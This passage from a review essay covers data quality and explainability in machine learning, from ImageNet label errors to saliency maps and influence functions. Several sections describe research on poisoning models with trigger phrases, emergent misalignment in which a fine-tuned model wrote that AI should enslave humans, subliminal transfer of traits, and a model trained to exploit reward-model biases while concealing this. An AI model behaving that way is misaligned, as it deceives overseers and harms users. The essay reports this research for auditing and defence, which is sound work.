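These figures are minimums, because the workers checked only examples that the model had flagged. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with the labels of 16%, which puts the total nearer 20% than 6%. Most of these additional faults are mild, though. In more than half of them, the image showed two of the listed objects and the label named only one. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better single label.

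Correcting the test labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Some of this reversal is automatic, since a prediction that matches an image's wrong label cannot also match the right one. Even so, the larger networks matched the wrong labels more often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

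Many companies' records are probably at least that bad. Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 old loans, 100 of which have the wrong outcome on file because a clerk misrecorded payments.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 900 correct labels | 765 | 783 |
| Agrees with the 100 wrong labels | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy the lender measures | 84.5% | 80.3% |
| True accuracy | 78.5% | 86.3% |

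Model A has learned which loans the clerk tends to misrecord, and the lender will choose it. Northcutt and colleagues therefore advise developers to correct test labels even when they can afford only rough labels for training.

### How early faults spread

Researchers who use ImageNet start with a finished dataset, but many developers have to collect their own. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. The interviewees built models for purposes such as detecting cancer, detecting landslides and assessing loans. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem causes a series of further problems later in the project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The study identifies four main causes:

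| Cause | Share affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions changed or were messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather moved traffic cameras, and the models stopped detecting violations |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | Developers discarded or corrected records without the expertise to judge them |
| Developers and data collectors had conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Teams had to repeat work, find new data or leave the project |
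| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | Teams threw away part or all of a dataset |

An Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When the team deployed it, patrollers said the predicted places were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the records. A test on the same records would not have revealed the problem. Patrollers who followed the model could have left other places unguarded.

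Problems caused by physical conditions took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. Practitioners usually watched the accuracy of the whole system and had no separate measure of data quality. They also had little incentive to check the data, because work on models led to publications and jobs.

The 92% is the share of interviewed practitioners who recalled a cascade. It doesn't show how many projects fail or how many failures come from bad data. The interviews were about data problems, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. They didn't similarly count failures caused by poor models.

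Their examples also complicate Ng's advice to discard unclear images. Several teams had trained on spotless pictures, and their models failed when dust, oil or water reached the lens. A few practitioners added noisy images to make models more robust. Either discarding or adding such images can be right. The steel plant can refocus its camera, so training on blurred images only makes its model less accurate. A rural clinic may not be able to keep its equipment clean, so its model needs to learn from dusty pictures.

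### Changing only the data

Comparing language models rarely shows what the data contributed, because developers change the network, the amount of computation and the text together. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that isolates the effect of the text. It supplies 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose how to filter the text, then train a model with fixed code and settings and score it on 53 tasks. If two models of the same size score differently, the cause is the choice of text, apart from some random variation.

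The most informative comparison used models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 280 billion tokens. Changing only the details of the model that selected the training text raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 35% to 44%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over guessing. Some other choices mattered far less. For instance, two methods of removing duplicate pages gave results within 0.2 points of each other on a broader set of tasks.

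The best filter was surprisingly crude. It compared the words and word pairs on each page with those in carefully chosen examples of good and bad text. Human judgements of quality were of only limited use for finding the pages that improved a model. People can recognise spam, but apparently can't tell very well which of two decent pages will improve a model more.

Experiments work better, and developers can start with small ones. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets across model sizes and found that scores from models with about 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores from models 17 times larger. The small runs took 26 hours of computing on one high-end chip, compared with 3,700 for the large ones.

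A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. Better text can therefore replace a good deal of computation, at least on exam-style tasks, which make up most of the benchmark.

Later work built on the benchmark and went beyond filtering. *Nemotron-CC* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, points out that strict filters discard about 90% of the text, which leaves too little variety for very long training runs. Its developers combined several filters and had a language model rewrite some of the pages. When they trained models on one trillion tokens, their best subset raised MMLU accuracy by 5.6 points over the DataComp-LM dataset. Developers now train models partly on the output of other models, which makes the origin of the text harder to establish.

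### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The same kind of experiment can show whether leaving something out of the data keeps a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

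The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtering held up more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

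Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could still find a dangerous document and use it. Filtering is also better suited to removing knowledge than to changing behaviour. Detailed facts about a pathogen come from documents that state them, which a filter can detect, but nobody knows which documents to remove to prevent a tendency to deceive.

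### Small or harmless-looking data with large effects

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionately more clean text.

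About 250 planted documents were enough, at every model size tested, to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens. For this attack, the result contradicts the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the result may not carry over to subtler ones or to much larger models.

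An auditor who found those documents would at least see that something was wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced effects that are harder to foresee. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

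In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a computer-security class. The model trained on this data showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. Someone checking only the code would have found the same faults in both datasets and could not have told that one of them would change the model's general conduct.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed even that clue. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and kept only the plain sequences. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a related experiment, the numbers came from a misaligned model, and the copy picked up some of its misalignment.

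Training on the numbers generally passed on the preference for owls only when the two models had started from the same weights. No one could find that preference by reading the numbers, because the effect depends on the network as well as the numbers. Data can therefore strongly shape a model's behaviour in ways that a careful reader of the data could not predict.

### Can data alone make a model explainable?

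Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, take the data-first argument further. They argue that faulty data makes agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, both unreliable and opaque. Records of past behaviour contain many patterns that occur together by coincidence. No change to the model, they say, can reveal which patterns matter unless the data also include cases where one occurs without the others.

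They propose a repeated cycle. Developers first rebalance the data, then add varied or artificial cases, train the model to behave consistently across them, and finally change inputs to test its explanations. One measure they use is the gap between the groups on which the model does worst and best:

Δ = max(loss by group) − min(loss by group)

If the lender's model has a loss of 0.1 for borrowers outside district B and 0.3 for those inside it, the gap is 0.2. A large gap suggests that the model relies on a pattern that fails for some people. But developers can compute the gap only for groups they have thought of or discovered, and Malarkkan and colleagues accept that hidden causes may remain in the data.

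The earlier postcode example, in which the people with missed payments were exactly those in district B, supports half of their argument. The records fit both a model that refuses people for missed payments and one that refuses them for their postcode, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as the type of model and its random starting weights. Only new cases, such as residents of district B who have paid on time, could distinguish the two patterns.

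The same example counts against the other half, the claim by Malarkkan and colleagues that models can give faithful explanations only if the data separate causes from coincidences. The lender can already find out which input its model uses by changing one input and running the application again. Better data would help the lender build a fairer model, but the lender doesn't need it to learn what the present model does.

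### What practitioners now mean by data quality

Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. The interviewees still wanted accurate and complete data, but they judged its quality by whether it could support a particular claim, for example that a car will brake for a pedestrian at night. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, so the findings may transfer poorly to fields such as lending.

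Several practitioners described no longer being able to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. Older driving software had separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, and engineers could test each one. A newer system may turn camera images directly into driving commands. When such a car does something wrong, engineers find it hard to tell whether the image, the training data or the network caused it, and they mostly rely on experiments to find out. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data biased how the model drove. Organisations make this harder by splitting responsibility for the sources, labels and models between teams, with nobody responsible for the whole chain.

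Because people can't check every label, one team uses its model to look for errors. It runs the model over all the data, treats an unusually high loss as a sign of a bad label, and corrects those examples before training again. But the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it may have learned their mistakes too. Such a method can miss most of the errors. About 11% of ImageNet images were flagged, but Northcutt and colleagues' expert review found that most of the faulty labels were among the other 89%.

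Now that models produce data, data quality also includes authenticity. One interviewee warned that artificial examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without covering the cases near the boundary between classes. Another trusted artificial depth measurements more than real ones taken outdoors, because the real sensors were unreliable. For agents, stored memory has become data too. A coding agent in one organisation behaved strangely until engineers cleared its corrupted memory and reloaded the code, though its original training data was fine. Only three people discussed agent memory in depth, so this finding is tentative.

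Developers of large language models also need data they can lawfully use. One interviewee added that deleting a person's record doesn't remove its influence on the model. If a lender fits a line to its customers' incomes and debts and then deletes one customer's record, the line still predicts her debt from her income.

The most troubling example was of vehicle crash data, because the most violent impacts destroy the recording hardware. A team might study 10,000 recorded crashes and overestimate how well it understands crashes. According to the interviewee, the missing 10% of crashes account for 95% of fatal accidents. Every record could be accurate, and neither checking the labels nor faithfully explaining the model would reveal the gap. To find it, the team would have to know what happens to the recorder in a severe crash.

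## Can explanations find faults in the data?

An explanation may reveal a fault that the model has learned, such as the lender's 15-point deduction for district B, but it can't reveal crashes that nobody recorded. Researchers have used explanations to find real faults in models that did well on ordinary tests.

### Asthma patients and intensive care

The pneumonia model that Lipton recounts came from an American project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient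 who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors had usually sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment caused the pattern.

Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% is accurate on the test patients, but if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthma patients home, 20% of them die. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called such a model good for health insurers but said that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers need to predict what happens to patients under their usual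 care, and the model does this correctly.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as deleting the asthma input. They still rejected the networks, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have advised against admitting them.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each. They used a type of model that is more flexible than a points score but still readable. It gives every input its own curve, adds up the heights of the curves, and includes a few tables for pairs of inputs:

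score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A points score is the special case of this kind of model in which the curves are straight lines and there are no tables. The new, readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the new model was roughly as accurate as they were.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but hadn't confirmed it.

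An odd curve for heart rate led the researchers to a different kind of fault. The curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they checked the records, they found no patient with a heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, which apparently meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. A simple chart of the recorded heart rates would also have shown this, without any model.

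A readable model is easy to edit. Doctors can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deciding how large the new term should be is harder, because the records mostly show asthma patients who received intensive care, and withholding care to collect better data would usually be unethical. Retraining without the asthma input may not solve the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and shift when developers add or remove inputs, so another input linked to asthma, such as wheezing, could take over some of its effect.

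### A tag on the horse photographs

With images, nobody can read the model directly, so researchers have to rely on post-hoc explanations. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues.) Both classifiers recognised horses very accurately.

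To find out how, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which is related to saliency maps and divides a model's output among the pixels. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

They then tested this reading by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision and hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The fault had not shown up in test accuracy because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, where the tag did indicate a horse.

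Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the work. Their method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, and a person then examines the groups. For horses, it found four:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag on an upright photograph
- a source tag on a wide photograph
- hurdles and other riding scenery

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the developers' software filled in the borders of images with other shapes. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue that the image showed an aeroplane. The researchers had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Checking the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because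 the software added the filling later. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* has since recreated the horse analysis with openly available tools.

A person still has to judge whether each group makes sense. Hurdles, for example, are a reasonable clue in a collection of sports photographs but a bad one in photographs a farmer takes in a field.

### X-rays from two places

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. One of their datasets combined 408 X-rays of COVID patients, taken from publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the letters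 that mark the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted whether an X-ray was labelled as COVID.

The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, which contained the same differences, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

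So a test on outside data showed that something was wrong, without any explanation method. The explanations helped to identify the problem. Saliency maps often highlighted the side markers, arrows and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to turn X-rays without COVID into ones that looked like COVID cases, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, as it should, but it often changed the markers and borders too.

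They confirmed one of these clues by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Hardly any of the 1,000 random patches they swapped for comparison had as large an effect.

Tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, and could still do so at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID at both the original and new hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is an estimate, since they measured the half of the performance that disappeared but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

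When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) announced that the models had ignored clinically significant signs and relied instead on features such as text markers. The study's 2020 version makes a more cautious claim, because some saliency maps highlighted the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they drew any maps, because anyone who read where the images came from could have predicted that the networks might learn to tell the sources apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues, however, found a tag that nobody seems to have noticed before.

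### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They ask whether she could discover this from explanations.

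The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer. They trained one network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image from children before puberty. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to images it had put in other classes and counting how many switched to the class that went with the shortcut. If more than 85% switched, they concluded that the network relied on the shortcut. They also trained normal networks for comparison, and fewer than 10% of images switched in those.

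For saliency maps, they used a visual similarity score. Two random images score close to 0, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, faulty network, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
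| Tagged image, normal network, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, faulty network against normal network | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

An engineer who suspects the tag can examine a tagged image, and the map will usually highlight the tag. But the second row shows that the maps also highlight it, somewhat less strongly, when the network doesn't use it, so she could easily reject a sound network.

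The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like the normal network's, so she is unlikely to notice the fault. With the other methods, the similarity is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did change. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. That seems fair, because the engineer has no sound network's maps to compare with, and a map of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

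They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with no false alarms for the tag, but it didn't reliably detect the blur. When the shortcut wasn't among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts didn't clearly indicate a problem.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

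| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradient maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three explanations made people more hesitant about the model, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their hesitation may have been unrelated to the shortcut.

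The study covers only images, and in its hardest test the investigator can't see the tagged images. A real investigator who has the training data could compute maps for those images and group them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. The engineer with the knee X-rays may have received only the finished network, in which case she couldn't do this.

### From a prediction back to the training records

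*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if developers removed or reweighted a training example. The lender could use it to estimate which old loans lower the scores of people in district B the most. If most of those loans date from the two years without reminders, the dates are a clue to the fault.

The lender's model is small, so the lender can answer the question exactly by deleting loans one at a time, retraining and comparing the scores. With a large network, this would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

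Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At that point, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. If developers remove one example z, the others pull the parameters to a new balance. The estimated move is

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example pulled on the parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, because the parameters move less in directions where the loss curves sharply.

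A model with one parameter is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, and the training values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. With a loss of ½(x − θ)², the best prediction is the mean, 10. For the value 30, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20. The Hessian is 1 and n is 5, so the estimated change from removing 30 is −20/5 = −4. The actual change is −5, because the mean of the other four values is 5.

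The estimate is too small because it divides by five examples when only four remain. Every estimate in this example is 20% too small, so the ranking of the five values is still correct. With 1,000 values, each estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

A larger error can appear in the next step, where researchers estimate how the removal affects the loss on a test case by multiplying the test case's gradient by the estimated change in the parameters. For a test value of 5, the loss is ½(5 − 10)² = 12.5 and the gradient is 5, so the estimated change in loss is 5 × (−4) = −20. That would leave a loss of −7.5, but a squared error can't be negative, and the true loss falls to 0. The estimate is too large because the formula assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate, when the loss curve actually flattens out.

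Deep networks make all of this worse. Their loss surface has many valleys, so a network retrained without one example may end up in a different valley, partly because the training order is random. Developers also usually stop training before the pulls cancel exactly. In some directions the surface is flat or curves downwards, so H has no usable inverse unless it is adjusted. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers can only approximate it.

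Some methods avoid the Hessian by using several copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, they calculate how much a training step on one example would have changed the loss on the test case, then add up the results. This takes account of the path that training took, but it is also an approximation, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies its sources of error.

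### Tracing what a language model says

Researchers now apply data attribution to large language models, using software built for models of that size, such as *dattri-LLM* (2026). But they disagree about which methods work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that BM25, a standard keyword-search method, does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

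This may be partly because the benchmarks measure different things. Some test whether a method finds documents that support the model's answer. Others test whether it predicts how outputs differ between new models trained on random parts of the data. Suppose 500 training documents state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. All of them support the answer, so a good search should return them. But removing any one would leave 499, and the model would almost certainly still answer "Canberra". A method that measures cause correctly should therefore give each document a score close to zero.

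OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, only searches for matching text. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. Within seconds, it finds stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and shows the documents that contain them. A user can see whether a surprising claim appears in the training data and whether it came from a joke or a reliable source. But a match doesn't establish that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the claim from many paraphrases that the search doesn't find.

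Methods that aim to measure cause also have problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. It studies rewriting the influential examples as an alternative and compares the effects of all three changes throughout training.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer accused of relying on one newspaper's articles could report the method that scores those articles lowest.

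*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers make decisions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that its distinctive contribution is explanation. Developers can already choose between two datasets by training small models on each, as Li and colleagues did. Attribution might show why one dataset worked better, and so what to collect next. Malarkkan and colleagues similarly use it as a noisy signal to help developers decide which data to fix in the next round. An error in this kind of work wastes some effort, but in a legal dispute over the newspaper's articles it could decide the case.

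### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe a game that tested whether investigators could find a fault that developers had planted in a language model. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some of the training text was invented documents describing such biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to act on these biases but not to admit it.

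Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, probing the model's behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the internals or the data mattered more, because no team had one without the other. Even the benefit of access is uncertain with only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance of it being the team with the least access would still be one in four.

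The data was also unusually easy to check, because the planted documents described the biases in plain words. A team with a good guess could confirm it with a text search. That would not have worked for the model that became hostile after training on insecure code, because nothing in those examples mentions hostility.

*AuditBench* (2026) allows broader comparisons. It contains 56 language models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery of users or secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that examine only the model's answers, especially ones that use other models to generate many varied prompts. This makes it less likely that the fourth team in the 2025 game failed simply because it couldn't see the model's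 internals.

Models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour were also much easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it. The 2025 game relied heavily on such documents, so its three successes may overstate how often investigators would find an objective that arose by accident.

### Screening the data before training

Investigators look for faults in a finished model. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, use a model's internal activity to look for trouble in the data before training begins. Their method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up:

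1. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and record its internal activity both times.
2. They subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity, which they call a persona vector.
3. They run the model on the proposed training examples and measure how far each answer lies along that direction, compared with the answer the model would have given by itself.

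If the training answers lie much further along the flattery direction than the model's own answers, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. Developers can then remove or inspect the worst examples. In real chat data, the method flagged some examples that a language model had missed when checking for the same trait.

The method can help with data that look harmless, because it measures how the model responds to the text and doesn't depend on a reader noticing a problem. But someone must name the trait first, as TCAV users must supply the concept, so a developer who screens only for flattery and fabrication will not learn whether the data also encourage hostility.

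### Doctors and nurses who edit the data

People who know the subject may notice faults that developers might not think to look for. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, asked 74 healthcare workers and trainees to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The training records had many zeros where real measurements should have been, much like the heart rates in the pneumonia data. They also included far more patients without diabetes than with it.

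All participants saw a dashboard that explained the model and the data, including SHAP scores for the inputs and an estimate of data quality. Half then edited the data by hand, choosing which inputs to keep and setting upper and lower limits for their values. The other half chose from automatic corrections. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

In the manual group, 84% of participants ended with a more accurate model than the original, compared with 67% in the automatic group. Of the changes participants tried, 71% improved accuracy in the manual group and 51% in the automatic group. Manual editing took more clicks and didn't significantly change how much participants trusted the system. Some found it worrying, and one wrote that "Incorrect changes can be too risky" when people edit medical data directly.

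The study shows that healthcare workers can improve a model by editing its data, at least for a small table of familiar measurements. It can't show how much the explanations helped, because every participant had them. Participants could also keep trying settings until one scored well, so some of the gains may be due to luck.

Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of whether the data got better. A limit on blood pressure could raise accuracy by removing patients who are hard to diagnose, but the model would still have to diagnose such patients in a clinic. In the pneumonia study, a doctor who corrected the asthma pattern would have lowered the model's accuracy on the test patients, so the correction would have counted as a failure.

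## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers must compare people who see an explanation with people who see the same model's output without one. Few of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed included any user study, so such experiments are uncommon.

The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose the lender's loan officers start to see an explanation beside each score. They may trust the model more, meaning they believe it or follow it more often. They may understand it better, meaning they can predict its output. Or their final decisions may become more accurate. Any of these can happen without the others. For instance, extra trust improves decisions only if officers follow the model more when it is right. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

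### A formula that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The others all saw the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model's formula was visible and whether it used two inputs or eight. The two-input formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

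After practicing on ten apartments, people judged twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of its value. The researchers made up one of the last apartments, giving it one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly, at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people with a hidden eight-input formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. On the invented apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't. The reported test statistics imply a small difference, about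 0.2 standard deviations. When 750 new people repeated the task with prices closer to the American average, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the model's formula no longer did any harm. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, by about a third of a standard deviation. The warning improved estimates, and among people who saw it, the formula made no significant difference.

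The formula was still useful to the researchers, who designed the trap by reading it and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A readable model can therefore help someone looking for faults, even if it doesn't help someone working through a queue of cases.

### Clinicians and a model that judged age

Experts might notice mistakes that online workers miss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions the model had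 used.

For three of the six cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The figures in the table are that baseline plus the reported changes.

| | No explanation | Heatmap |
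|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by about 2.3 points, which may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without the models.

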